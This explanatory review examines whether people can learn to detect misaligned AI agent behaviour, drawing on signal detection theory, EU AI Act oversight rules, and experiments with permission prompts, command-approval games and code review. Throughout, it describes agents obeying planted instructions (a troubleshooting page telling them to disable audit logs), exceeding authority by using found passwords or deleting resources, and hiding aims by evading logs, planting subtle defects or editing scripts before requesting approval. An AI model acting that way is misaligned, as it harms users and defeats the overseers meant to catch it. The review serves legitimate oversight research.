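# Can people be trained to detect misaligned behaviour in AI agents?

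## What an overseer must notice and how detection is scored

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as running commands, using websites, editing files, sending messages or installing software. Unlike a chatbot, which leaves the user to act on its answers, an agent acts itself, sometimes over hundreds of steps, so a wrong step may do damage before anyone hears of it. Companies and lawmakers therefore usually want an overseer, a person who watches, approves or checks the agent's work and can stop or correct it. This safeguard works only if the overseer notices when something has gone wrong. Experiments can measure how often people notice and whether training makes them better at it, provided the experimenters specify which failures they mean and how they count them.

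*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention, and judges it by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Detecting errors is only one part of oversight. According to the paper, effective oversight depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is, and whether the available interventions work. Training directly affects only the overseer's capability, so it helps little if the screen does not show the fault or the stop button does nothing.

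People oversee agents in three main ways. The most granular is answering permission prompts, which are requests for the user to approve or refuse a single action before the agent takes it. When the AI company Anthropic published *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, its programming agent, Claude Code, asked by default before running commands or modifying files. Willison (2026) reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that from 14 August 2026 new sessions on most plans would instead start in a mode that hands these approvals to an automated monitor. Such a monitor is software, usually another AI model, that checks an agent's actions and flags or blocks some of them. In the design Anthropic described, the user becomes involved again once the monitor has refused three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

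An overseer watching live sees the agent's actions as they happen and can interrupt at any time. Nothing prompts the overseer for a decision, so they have to choose when to make one as well as what it should be.

The remaining form of oversight is checking finished work before accepting it, as when a programmer reviews a code change or an analyst checks a spreadsheet. The overseer has more time to think, but the agent has already acted, and the evidence is the work itself plus any account the agent gives of it. The typical danger is a silent defect, a fault that the visible checks do not reveal, as when a program runs and passes its tests but produces the wrong figures.

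These arrangements place different demands on people. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, names five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI, including limited attention and throughput, and verification that only an expert can do. Prompts and live watching mostly demand attention. Checking finished work depends more on expertise, since even a reviewer with enough time cannot see an error in a field they do not know. Training that helps with either attention or expertise may therefore do nothing for the other.

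### Four kinds of failure

Anthropic's engineers list four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action, and these are useful categories for what an overseer may face.

An agent makes an honest error when it misunderstands the situation, for example by deleting a shared resource that it took for a test copy. A prompt injection is an instruction that an outsider plants in a file, a web page or the output of a tool, and that diverts the agent from the user's task to the attacker's. In what Anthropic calls overeager behaviour, the agent understands the goal and works towards it but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by using a password it happened to find or removing something that was in its way. An agent may also secretly pursue a goal of its own while appearing to work on the user's task. Anthropic wrote, before the August change, that it did not then see this in practice,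 though it tested every model for it before release.

Misaligned behaviour is action that serves an aim the user or developer did not intend, which excludes honest mistakes. The clearest case is an agent that secretly pursues another aim. An agent that obeys an attacker's planted instruction also fits the definition, even though the aim is not its own. Unauthorised action is a borderline case, because the agent pursues the user's aim by means the user did not authorise.

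An overseer often cannot tell from an action alone whether an agent has made an honest error, been manipulated, exceeded its authority or tried to hide something. Suppose that Priya asks an agent to repair a nightly backup that keeps failing because the disk is full. The agent asks for permission to switch off the server's audit log, which records who did what on the machine, and to delete the old entries. Priya would see the same command and the same prompt in any of these cases. The agent may have mistaken the log for leftover debugging output. It may have read a troubleshooting page containing a line, invisible to Priya, that told AI agents to disable logging first. It may have identified the log correctly but want to delete it anyway to free space, which goes beyond anything she authorised. Or it may be trying to avoid leaving a record of what it does next.

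Real incidents are no easier to classify. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent deleted remote branches (copies of a project held on a shared server) after misinterpreting an instruction. The company counts this as overeager behaviour, but an overseer could as easily call it an honest error.

Priya should refuse the command whatever the cause, and Anthropic likewise says of its monitor that the defence is to block the action regardless of cause. The cause matters for training, however, because different failures leave different clues. To catch an honest error, she needs to know what the log is. To catch an unauthorised action, she has to compare the command with what she asked for. Anthropic notes that this can be tricky because there is no hostile reasoning to find, only sensible problem-solving carried too far. A planted instruction appears in what the agent read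 some steps earlier. A hidden aim may leave no trace in any single step, and the agent may supply a good explanation for each one. Learning to spot reckless deletions therefore doesn't show that a person can spot concealment. Transfer means that a skill carries over to failures that were not in the training, and a result for one kind of failure can't show whether this happens for the others.

### Hits, false alarms and what lies behind them

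Nobody has a full list of the failures that overseers missed in ordinary use, so researchers mostly plant failures, called seeded failures, and count who notices them. Each action the overseer judges then has one of four outcomes. The *Signal Detection Theory Handout*, a teaching text, illustrates them with a radiologist looking for a tumour on a scan. If there is a tumour, seeing it is a hit and overlooking it is a miss. If there is no tumour, seeing one is a false alarm and finding nothing is a correct rejection.

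Two proportions summarise how well an overseer detects failures. The hit rate, H, is the share of real failures that the overseer flags. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless actions that the overseer flags. Engineers who test automated monitors often report the false negative rate, 1 − H, instead of the hit rate, and they call F the false positive rate.

A hit rate alone does not measure skill. Someone who refuses every request without reading it catches every failure and has H = 1. Accuracy alone does not measure skill either. If 10 actions in 10,000 are bad, someone who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time but catches none of the bad actions.

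Psychologists used signal detection theory to address this problem long before AI agents existed. According to Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, the theory can apply to any area of psychology in which people must tell two types of stimulus apart. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to the oversight of AI, treating inaccurate and unfair outputs as the failures that overseers must detect.

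The theory assumes that each action leaves the overseer with some degree of suspicion. For harmless actions, suspicion follows a bell curve. For failures, it follows another bell curve with the same width but a higher average. The curves overlap because some harmless actions look alarming and some failures look innocent. The overseer flags any action that raises suspicion above a certain level. Performance depends on how far apart the curves are and where the overseer sets that level.

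The distance between the curves is sensitivity: how well an overseer tells failures from harmless actions, apart from any general readiness to flag. Its symbol is d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The level is the response criterion, which is how much suspicion an overseer needs before flagging something:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. A d′ of zero means no ability to discriminate. The value of c is positive for an overseer who is reluctant to flag and negative for one who flags readily. Someone who refuses 99% of requests at random has H = 0.99 and F = 0.99, which gives a d′ of 0 (no skill) and a c of about −2.33 (extreme suspicion).

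A more capable overseer might have H = 0.80 and F = 0.05. Sensitivity is then 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.49 using unrounded values, and c is about 0.40, a mild reluctance to flag. These are good scores, but suppose this person reviews 10,000 actions of which 10 are bad. The overseer catches 8 of the bad actions and raises about 500 false alarms, which is 5% of the 9,990 harmless ones. Only 8 of the roughly 508 flags are right, or under 2%.

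The share of flags that are right depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all actions that are failures. If 1,000 of the 10,000 actions had been bad, the same overseer would have made 800 correct flags and 450 wrong ones, so 64% of the flags would have been right. Experiments that plant failures in a large share of trials therefore make a flag far more likely to be right than it would be in daily work. For half the flags to be right when only 10 in 10,000 actions are bad, an overseer with the same hit rate would need a false alarm rate of about 0.08% and a d′ of about 4. Even this calculation is optimistic, because it holds the hit rate at 0.80, while laboratory studies find that people miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare.

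### How training can change the score

Training could make the overseer better at telling bad actions from acceptable ones, change how readily they flag actions, or both. The table starts from the overseer above and applies the formulas to each possibility, again with 10 bad actions in 10,000. The counts are averages, and the false alarms are rounded.

| Overseer | H | F | d′ | c | Bad actions caught | False alarms |
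|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.80 | 0.05 | 2.49 | 0.40 | 8.0 | 500 |
| More suspicious, equally skilled | 0.89 | 0.11 | 2.49 | 0 | 8.9 | 1,070 |
| More skilled, equally suspicious | 0.86 | 0.03 | 3.00 | 0.40 | 8.6 | 290 |
| More skilled and more suspicious | 0.93 | 0.07 | 3.00 | 0 | 9.3 | 670 |

The overseer who has only become more suspicious has a higher hit rate than the one who has learned to tell failures from acceptable behaviour. However, the first overseer's false alarms have more than doubled, while the second's have fallen by over 40%. If a trial reports only how many seeded failures people caught before and after a course, readers cannot distinguish these two outcomes.

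Extra suspicion can be useful. If a miss means a deleted database and a false alarm means half a minute's delay, an employer may want overseers to adopt a lower criterion. But a one-line instruction to refuse whenever in doubt might achieve as much, and the extra false alarms interrupt work every day. The stronger claim, that people can learn to detect misaligned behaviour, requires a rise in d′ on failures they did not see in the course.

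When H is exactly 1 or F is exactly 0, z is infinite, so analysts adjust the counts slightly before calculating. If the two bell curves differ in width, d′ can change even when only the criterion has moved. Small samples are a bigger problem than either of these. An overseer who catches 8 of 10 seeded failures has an observed hit rate of 80%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 94%. If each participant sees only one seeded failure, researchers can estimate the group's hit rate but can't get a useful d′ for any individual.

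### What EU law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act legally requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists uses in education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine among them. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose, so an agent that screens job applicants may well qualify, while one that tidies a programmer's files ordinarily would not.

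The European Commission's *Article 14* deals with design and requires the provider to supply a system that overseers can understand, including its capacities and limitations. They must also be able to detect anomalies and unexpected performance, interpret the system's output, override it, and stop it safely. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to give oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them.

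These duties are not yet binding. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, left the wording of both articles unchanged but set new dates. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Systems already in use before then generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Providers and deployers of all AI systems already have a broader duty on AI literacy, which the same amendment softened. They must take measures to support their staff's literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

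Neither article sets a hit rate or any other score that an overseer must reach. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, examines how hard it will be to enforce the duty on awareness of automation bias. It finds that the focus on providers does not adequately address design and context, which also cause the bias.

Those causes of the bias lie in how a system is built and the setting in which people use it, and warning the overseer changes neither. *How to Test for Compliance* describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly empirical evaluations of whether oversight works. A certificate of attendance could satisfy a checklist. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls oversight effective only when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, and showing that would take a test that includes both failures and harmless actions.

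## Experiments on approving an agent's commands one by one

Permission prompts are the easiest form of oversight to score, because the overseer must answer yes or no and the experimenter knows which answer is right. Three tests from the summer of 2026 used them. Anthropic inserted one dangerous command into each of 1,053 paid testers' work. A browser game showed players harmless and dangerous commands in quick succession. A smaller experiment asked people without a software background to supervise a simulated assistant that sometimes did more than they had asked. None of these tests trained anyone, and none used an agent that hid an aim of its own.

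### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic reported its experiment in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode, its automated monitor, would become the default in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited the testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

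Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a hit rate of 13.6% (95% confidence interval roughly 12% to 16%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 of the 910 that testers had approved. Testers caught only six that auto mode let through.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Anthropic had said in March that it built the monitor because people who keep clicking "approve" gradually stop paying close attention, and the drop in testers' refusals fits that explanation.

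However, tiredness within the session explains only a small part of the result, because testers who saw the dangerous command early still approved it about 83% of the time.

The decline is also less certain than the overall rate. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different points in the session, rather than the same people as they tire. Anthropic does not say how the experimenters chose when to make the swap, or how many testers were in the early and late groups. If the timing was random, the decline is good evidence of fatigue. But if the timing depended on how the session went, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

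### What the 13.6% measures

An overseer in this test could tell that the command was dangerous by reading and understanding it. That isn't enough when a harmless-looking command serves an attacker's planted instruction or a hidden aim, so people might catch even fewer of these subtler failures.

In other respects, the experiment may understate people's ability to detect misbehaviour. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so someone who noticed a destructive command in a throwaway environment might have let it run to get on with the paid task, which would have counted as a miss. The vendor recorded what testers clicked, and Anthropic reports no follow-up question about whether they had seen anything odd. The result therefore measures how often testers refused a command, which could be less often than they noticed a problem.

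The testers' expertise is also unclear. Anthropic calls them "paid professional testers" in its text but "paid developers" in the caption of its chart, which Willison reproduces. An experienced developer would recognise most destructive commands on sight, but someone who tests finished apps might not. This matters for training because a course on dangerous commands could help people who read the prompt without understanding it, but would do little for people who never read it.

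The largest gap is the false alarm rate. The testers answered many ordinary prompts, but Anthropic does not report how often they refused those, so the 13.6% hit rate does not show whether they could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. If they also refused 13.6% of the harmless prompts, their sensitivity (d′) was zero and the 143 catches were luck. If they refused only 0.5%, d′ was about 1.5, which would mean they could tell the two apart moderately well but rarely refused anything.

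The August account gives no false alarm rate for auto mode either. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites earlier Anthropic figures of 0.4% false alarms on real traffic and 17% misses on real overeager actions. An outside benchmark of ambiguous requests gave much worse results. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, false alarms on that benchmark rose from 9.2% to 34.8% as the scenario's stakes increased, and 93 of the 253 actions that changed something bypassed the monitor because they were file edits, which it allowed by default. The 89% therefore measures performance on one set of clearly dangerous commands, and is weak evidence of how the monitor handles requests whose limits are unclear.

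Anthropic published the figures itself, and the experiment supported the default setting of a product it sells. Searches found no fuller report with the list of commands, the raw counts by session length or the testers' instructions. Press coverage such as Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) repeats the company's numbers. Willison accepts that constant approval leads to careless clicking, but points out that the monitor still missed 11% of the commands. He also calls for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

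Users discussing the announcement on the programmers' forum Hacker News raised a different objection. Several said they use approval prompts to steer the agent and rarely expect to stop a disaster. One approves everything by hand to keep the agent from wasting effort on features nobody requested, and admits to "not even reading the commands", only checking the general direction. Another said the agent often tries harmless things the user didn't want, and that auto mode would let those through. Anthropic's experiment did not measure this kind of supervision. The first user's habit also shows how a person can follow the agent's work and still approve a destructive command.

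Anthropic still advises people to personally review the agent's actions before high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that customers depend on. The 13.6% hit rate doesn't necessarily contradict this advice, because it comes from testers who were answering one routine prompt after another and had no reason to expect trouble. The experiment didn't test people who had decided in advance that a change was risky.

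### A game in which a third of the commands are threats

The other large data set comes from the website Scale X, whose author built a browser game about supervising a coding agent. For 60 seconds, players approve or deny the agent's commands, knowing that some are dangerous. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses over 40,000 plays and about 409,000 decisions, which is around ten decisions per play, or one every six seconds. About 34% of the commands were threats, or three or four per play.

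The average player missed one threat in three. About 7% of players approved every command. Another 35.2% caught every threat, but only 20.8% of all players did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. So about four in ten of the players who caught every threat did so partly by blocking many safe commands.

Players missed some kinds of threat far more often than others:

| Kind of threat | Example | Share missed |
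|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | Deleting everything on the disk | 11.7% |
| Lasting change to the system | Adding a hidden scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running outside code | Installing a package with a deceptively similar name | 33.4% |
| Reaching beyond the project | Reading the user's cloud credentials | 35.0% |

The most-missed command was `npm run analyze`, which players approved 64.7% of the time. The program npm runs scripts that a project has stored under short names, so the command alone doesn't show what will happen. But in the game, the agent's history just above the prompt showed the script, including a step that sent its output to an outside address. Two similar commands, `npm run setup` and `npm run deploy`, were also among the eight most-missed of the game's 37 threats. Overall, players missed these three commands 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4%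 for other attacks of the same general type.

Players also blocked many commands that the author considered harmless. They blocked a command to fetch packages from a company's internal server 59% of the time, a command to delete `dist/` (build output that a programmer can regenerate) 45% of the time, and a command to free a network port 43% of the time. The author picked these three as examples of overblocking, so they don't show the overall false alarm rate, which the write-up doesn't report.

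These errors suggest that many players judged a command by how alarming it looked. They blocked the harmless change of package server more often than the malicious `analyze` script (59% against about 35%). Players who only became more suspicious would block both more often. To tell them apart, players need to know that a script's name can hide what it does, and to make a habit of reading the history before answering. Both seem teachable, though the game did not test whether anyone learned them.

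Some commands had no clear right answer. For example, 45.9% of players approved a command to read `~/.zshrc`, a file of personal settings for the command line. The file is harmless on many machines, but some developers keep passwords for online services in it. The prompt doesn't show which kind of machine the agent is on, so a player's answer is partly a guess about which kind the author had in mind.

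scalex.dev quotes a commenter who raised a problem that goes beyond the game. An agent that can edit project files without asking could change what a build script does, then request permission to run the build. The command would look the same as the one the user approved yesterday, so even a careful reader would see nothing wrong. Teaching people to recognise dangerous commands would not help, because the user would have to inspect the edited files to catch the change.

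It is hard to tell from the game how attention changes over time. Players improved over the first few commands and then missed more towards the end. The author sees some sign of fatigue but also suggests that players rushed as the clock ran out. The game lasts only a minute, so we can't learn much from it about a day of routine approvals. The early improvement might be learning, since the game freezes for a couple of seconds after a mistake, but players may equally have been getting used to the controls.

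The sample also has weaknesses. The players chose to take part, and the figures count plays rather than players, so one person may appear many times and remember the answers. scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?* reports that a few people sent invented scores straight to the server, including one who claimed to have reviewed 465 commands in the 60 seconds. It describes itself as a game, not an academic study.

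### Why the two miss rates cannot be compared

Anthropic's testers missed 86.4% of dangerous commands and the game's players missed about a third. Because the two groups were doing different things, these figures don't show that the players were better at the job or that a warning more than halves the miss rate.

A player of the game has chosen to look for threats, knows they are coming, and has probably seen one within a few seconds. Spotting them scores points, so refusing is part of the game. Anthropic's tester had come to do some coding and had seen only ordinary prompts before the swap. A refusal interrupted the tester's paid work and brought no visible reward. A Hacker News commenter made this point about the game, arguing that real commands should be innocuous 99% of the time and that people do not become fatigued when they already know they are doing something dangerous.

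Under signal detection theory, a change in response criterion alone could produce a large difference in detection rates. Suppose that an overseer can tell harmful commands from harmless ones equally well in both settings, with a d′ of 1.5. In the game, she expects threats and flags readily, so she catches 66% of them and wrongly refuses about 14% of harmless commands. In the coding study, she expects no threats and flags only what seems outrageous to her, so she catches 13.6% and wrongly refuses about 0.5%.

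This doesn't prove that the criterion explains the real gap. Some testers may have stopped reading the prompts, which would leave them with no sensitivity to what the prompts contained. The game also included disguised attacks, while Anthropic used only clear ones. Without false alarm rates from both groups, we can't tell how much each factor contributed.

Players caught about 88% of the obviously destructive commands, with only a few seconds for each. If Anthropic's commands were of that type and its testers knew as much as the players, most of the testers' misses came from not looking or not caring, rather than from ignorance. Teaching people which commands are dangerous would then not address the main cause. But the testers may have known less than the players, and Anthropic has not published the commands, so this remains a guess.

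### Actions that go beyond the user's request

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports both kinds of error. In the study, US residents from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and errands. Yan fixed the main analyses in advance. The assistant took 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants saw a plain-language description of what each action would do, so the unauthorised actions were not concealed, and no attacker was involved.

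In one group, 34 people decided whether to approve each action. They blocked 59.6% of the unauthorised actions and let 94.1% of the necessary ones run, a false alarm rate of 5.9%. These group averages give a d′ of about 1.8 and a criterion of about 0.66, so participants could tell the two kinds of action apart fairly well but leaned towards approval.

The average hides large differences between actions. Thirty of the 34 participants approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling. Excluding the airport call, the group blocked about 68% of the unauthorised actions. Many people presumably saw the call as helpful, and Yan distinguishes what the task authorised from what a participant might personally want. An approval counted as a miss may therefore be a deliberate choice to accept a small extra action.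 This is less of a problem with a command that wipes a disk, and it makes Yan's hit rate hard to compare with either of the other two.

Another group of 35 set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending or publishing information, deleting, and reading private data. They blocked only about 40% of the unauthorised actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to decide most cases through permission prompts. They approved 133 of the 199 unauthorised actions they were prompted about (66.8%), compared with 40.3% in the group that decided everything case by case.

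Part of that difference in approvals is a selection effect, because anyone who chose "never" for a category did not see its prompts, and the people left to answer them may have been more permissive. This effect cannot explain why the rule-setting group blocked less overall, since that total includes the actions its "never" rules stopped. Yan added some participants to this group after the random assignment had ended, so the comparison is not fully randomised. The result is still a reason to doubt training that consists of asking people to reflect on what an agent should be allowed to do, because these participants had done so minutes earlier and it did not make them stricter when the requests arrived.

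Participants in every group, including the one that blocked least, reported a high level of control. People's confidence after a course would therefore be a poor measure of whether it had worked.

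## Experiments on watching an agent and checking its work

Without permission prompts, an overseer has to notice for themselves when an agent's work needs a closer look. Between September 2025 and October 2026, four research groups published experiments on how well people do this, using code with silent defects, faulty software tests, websites that manipulate their visitors, and wrong answers to research questions. The agents made errors or were misled by websites, but none had a hidden aim, so the results may not carry over to an agent that works against its user.

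### Code that passes its checks but does the wrong thing

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six small programming tasks with a coding agent. Each task was to write a single function, such as one that totals members' charges or merges overlapping class times. The agent wrote its code directly into the file. Participants could then read and edit it, run it on their own inputs, question the agent, and run a set of automatic checks. The code had to pass these checks before participants could submit it, but the researchers warned them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

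The researchers controlled what the agent wrote. Each round had three tasks: one with correct code, one with a silent defect that passed the checks, and one with code that failed the checks and came with a comment exposing the fault. Every participant did two rounds, and the order of the three conditions varied between participants. That gave 72 tasks with a silent defect, 71 of which gave usable results.

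Participants readily identified the visible failures but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). Dissanayake and colleagues went through the participants' messages to the agent, test runs and edits to see how far each attempt got.

| Stage reached | All 71 tasks | First round (36) | Second round (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required checks | 65 | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk connected to the task's requirements | 40 | 18 | 22 |
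| Produced evidence that showed the defect | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it by this route | 26 | 9 | 17 |
| Fixed it by any route | 28 | 10 | 18 |

The two extra fixes in the last row came from participants who skipped the middle stages. At least one of them read the code and corrected it.

In most of the 43 misses, the participant never tested the requirement that the code broke. Participants relied on the required checks alone in six of these tasks. In another 23 they checked further, but only in a generic way, for example by rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to "check" its solution. Of the remaining 14, five participants tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect, five produced output that showed the defect but misread it, and four recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it. The exact counts depend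 on judgement. One researcher classified the participants' actions, and a second, who independently classified about a quarter of them, agreed 75% of the time. But the majority is large enough that some misclassification would not change the main finding.

The billing task shows why generic checking fails. The function had to add up a member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's version also ignored refunds. A test with an approved charge of $40 and a cancelled charge of $15 would check a real requirement, but the faulty code would still return the correct total of $40 and pass. With an approved charge of $40 and a refund of $40, the code would return $40 instead of zero. Only a test that includes a refund, or a careful reading of the code, reveals the mistake.

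The billing defect was the easiest of the six, and 9 of 12 participants fixed it. Only 1 of 12 fixed the class-times function, which merged back-to-back classes as well as overlapping ones. To notice the fault, a participant had to try two classes where one ends at the minute the other begins, or spot a `<=` in the code that should have been a `<`. Because the rates ranged from 8% to 75%, the overall rate of 39% reflects these six defects more than people's general ability. The range also matters because an agent with a hidden aim could choose to plant a harder fault. It could also lie when asked to check its own work, which would make one of the most common generic checks worthless.

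### Confidence, skill and time spent

After each task, participants rated how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a defect (79%), they chose 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so an employer could not find the missed defects by asking people how sure they were.

Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked would work a little better. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a point higher on the one they caught. The ratings were useful only for comparing a person with themselves, because people who generally rated themselves as thorough did not check more than others. Participants also spent longer on the defects they fixed (10.8 minutes on average, against 5.8 for those they missed),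 though some of the difference is the time it takes to make a repair. The researchers also recorded eye movements and heart rate, but these did not reliably distinguish the defects participants caught from those they missed.

Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Only six participants were beginners and only seven were advanced, so these percentages could easily change in a larger sample. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which is a reason to doubt that people learn to oversee agents just by using them a lot.

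*Looks Fine to Me* does not report the false alarm rate (how often participants "corrected" code that was already right), so their sensitivity (d′) cannot be calculated. Defects were also far more common than in ordinary work, since four of every six tasks contained a defect of one kind or the other.

### Did seeing their results make people better?

Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done, and 26 of the 36 learned that they had let through at least one defect. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 10 of 36 (28%) in the first round to 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. The rise remained statistically significant after the researchers allowed for differences between the tasks.

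Feedback may have caused the rise, but practice could also explain it, because every participant saw their results and there was no comparison group without feedback. By the second round, people had used the interface for three full tasks and had a better idea of what such a function tends to get wrong.

They may also have become suspicious of the experiment. One participant, who had thought all three solutions were good, concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more carefully from then on. That suspicion was correct and useful in this experiment, but an overseer who brought it to a job in which nearly all the agent's work is sound would spend a lot of time for each defect found. The design also made it somewhat predictable which solution would fail, because each participant met the three conditions in the same order in both rounds. Anyone whose second solution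 had failed in the first round could have guessed that the second task needed the closest checking, although nothing in the paper suggests that anyone did.

Participants were no more likely to do extra checking in the second round, but they recognised the defect more often when they had produced evidence of it. They did so in 11 of 15 such tasks in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. Better understanding would have this effect, but so would a lower response criterion, because a person who expects a trap is quicker to treat an odd result as a fault. The flat rate of extra checking is not evidence against greater suspicion, since over 90% of participants were already doing some in the first round and the rate had little room to rise.

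Feedback did not make people's confidence a better indicator of whether their solutions were right. Average confidence on silent-defect tasks was 4.17 before they saw their results and 4.09 afterwards, and they remained nearly as sure of their wrong solutions as of their right ones. A trial designed to test training would show the results to a random half of participants and count needless changes to correct code as well as fixes.

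### What happens after a visible failure

In interviews before the experiment, one regular user of AI told Dissanayake and colleagues that a citation to a non-existent article "snapped me out of it". The researchers therefore looked at whether a visible failure made people more careful on later tasks.

Overall, a visible failure did not make participants noticeably more likely to fix silent defects. They fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round and 40% of those that came after it. But the timing seemed to matter. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after the visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. One possible reading is that a single success from the agent was enough to restore people's trust.

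The evidence for that is thin. Only six people had the conditions in that order, so all 11 tasks came from them, and they may have been worse at finding defects. The tasks also differed between the two groups, although the gap remained when the researchers adjusted for each task's difficulty. The paper reports that 40% of the 35 tasks were fixed, which requires 14 fixes, but the groups' 12 and 1 total only 13, or 37%. With so few tasks, one more fix in the smaller group would double its rate. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If a larger study confirmed it, a single demonstration of failure at the start of a course would do little to help people after a few successful tasks.

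### Reviewing an AI's tests instead of its code

Reading code is slow, so some researchers have proposed that people review something shorter, such as assertions. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a program's result meets a condition and raises an error if it doesn't. If an AI writes the assertions, a programmer can check those few lines and use them to catch mistakes in the rest of the code. This approach depends on programmers being able to tell good assertions from bad ones.

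*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professionals. Each programmer saw up to ten short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, and decided whether the assertion described the function correctly. Half the assertions in the pool were wrong. These errors were unintentional mistakes by a language model, and the study did not involve an agent.

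Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones. If a rejection counts as a flag, the hit rate is 0.49 and the false alarm rate 0.26. These group averages give a d′ of about 0.6, which means participants were only weakly able to tell correct assertions from incorrect ones. They also give a criterion of about 0.3, which indicates a mild reluctance to reject. Participants' confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

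The gap was widest for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, listing each once. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right answer is [1]. The faulty assertion required [1, 1], because it kept duplicates from the first list. Only 10% of participants rejected it, while 92% accepted the correct version. To see the fault, they had to think of a list with a repeated number, much as participants in the billing task had to think of a refund. But participants were not always reluctant to reject assertions. On another function, they rejected 82% of the faulty assertions and 82% of the correct ones, so they could not tell the two apart.

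Kaufman and colleagues originally set out to test whether explanations help, and they registered their prediction in advance. They added AI-written comments describing what each assertion did. The comments did not improve people's judgements overall, even when the comments were accurate. People did worst with comments that left out part of what the assertion required, getting 54% of judgements right, compared with 63% when there was no comment. That difference could be chance, but accuracy was significantly lower with the incomplete comments than with comments that matched the assertion exactly. People were also significantly more confident with the incomplete comments than with none.

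Ten more programmers then worked through five functions each while thinking aloud. Of their 50 judgements, 11 were wrong, and seven of those involved a gut feeling that the assertion looked right or wrong. Some participants tried to think of an input that would break the assertion, but usually only to confirm a fault they already suspected. People therefore tend to miss a faulty assertion that they don't suspect, because they don't look for the input that would expose it. A course could teach people to look for such an input every time, and an experiment could measure whether they do, but neither Kaufman and colleagues nor Dissanayake and colleagues tried to teach this.

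Whether general expertise helps is less clear than the coding-agent experiment suggested. Kaufman and colleagues, with more than twice as many participants as that experiment, found no sign that programming experience, Python skill or practice in writing assertions predicted accuracy. However, they used narrower material, consisting of single functions with assertions from language models that are now several generations old. Their participants also judged the assertions by reading them, whereas those in the coding-agent experiment could run the code, and skilled programmers may gain more from that.

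### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

According to *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), people who watch an agent use websites step in when it ignores a requirement such as a price limit, when it gets stuck repeating the same action, or when they want to prevent a mistake they could not undo. Most of these problems are easy to see on the screen, but the signs that a website is designed to mislead its visitors are less obvious.

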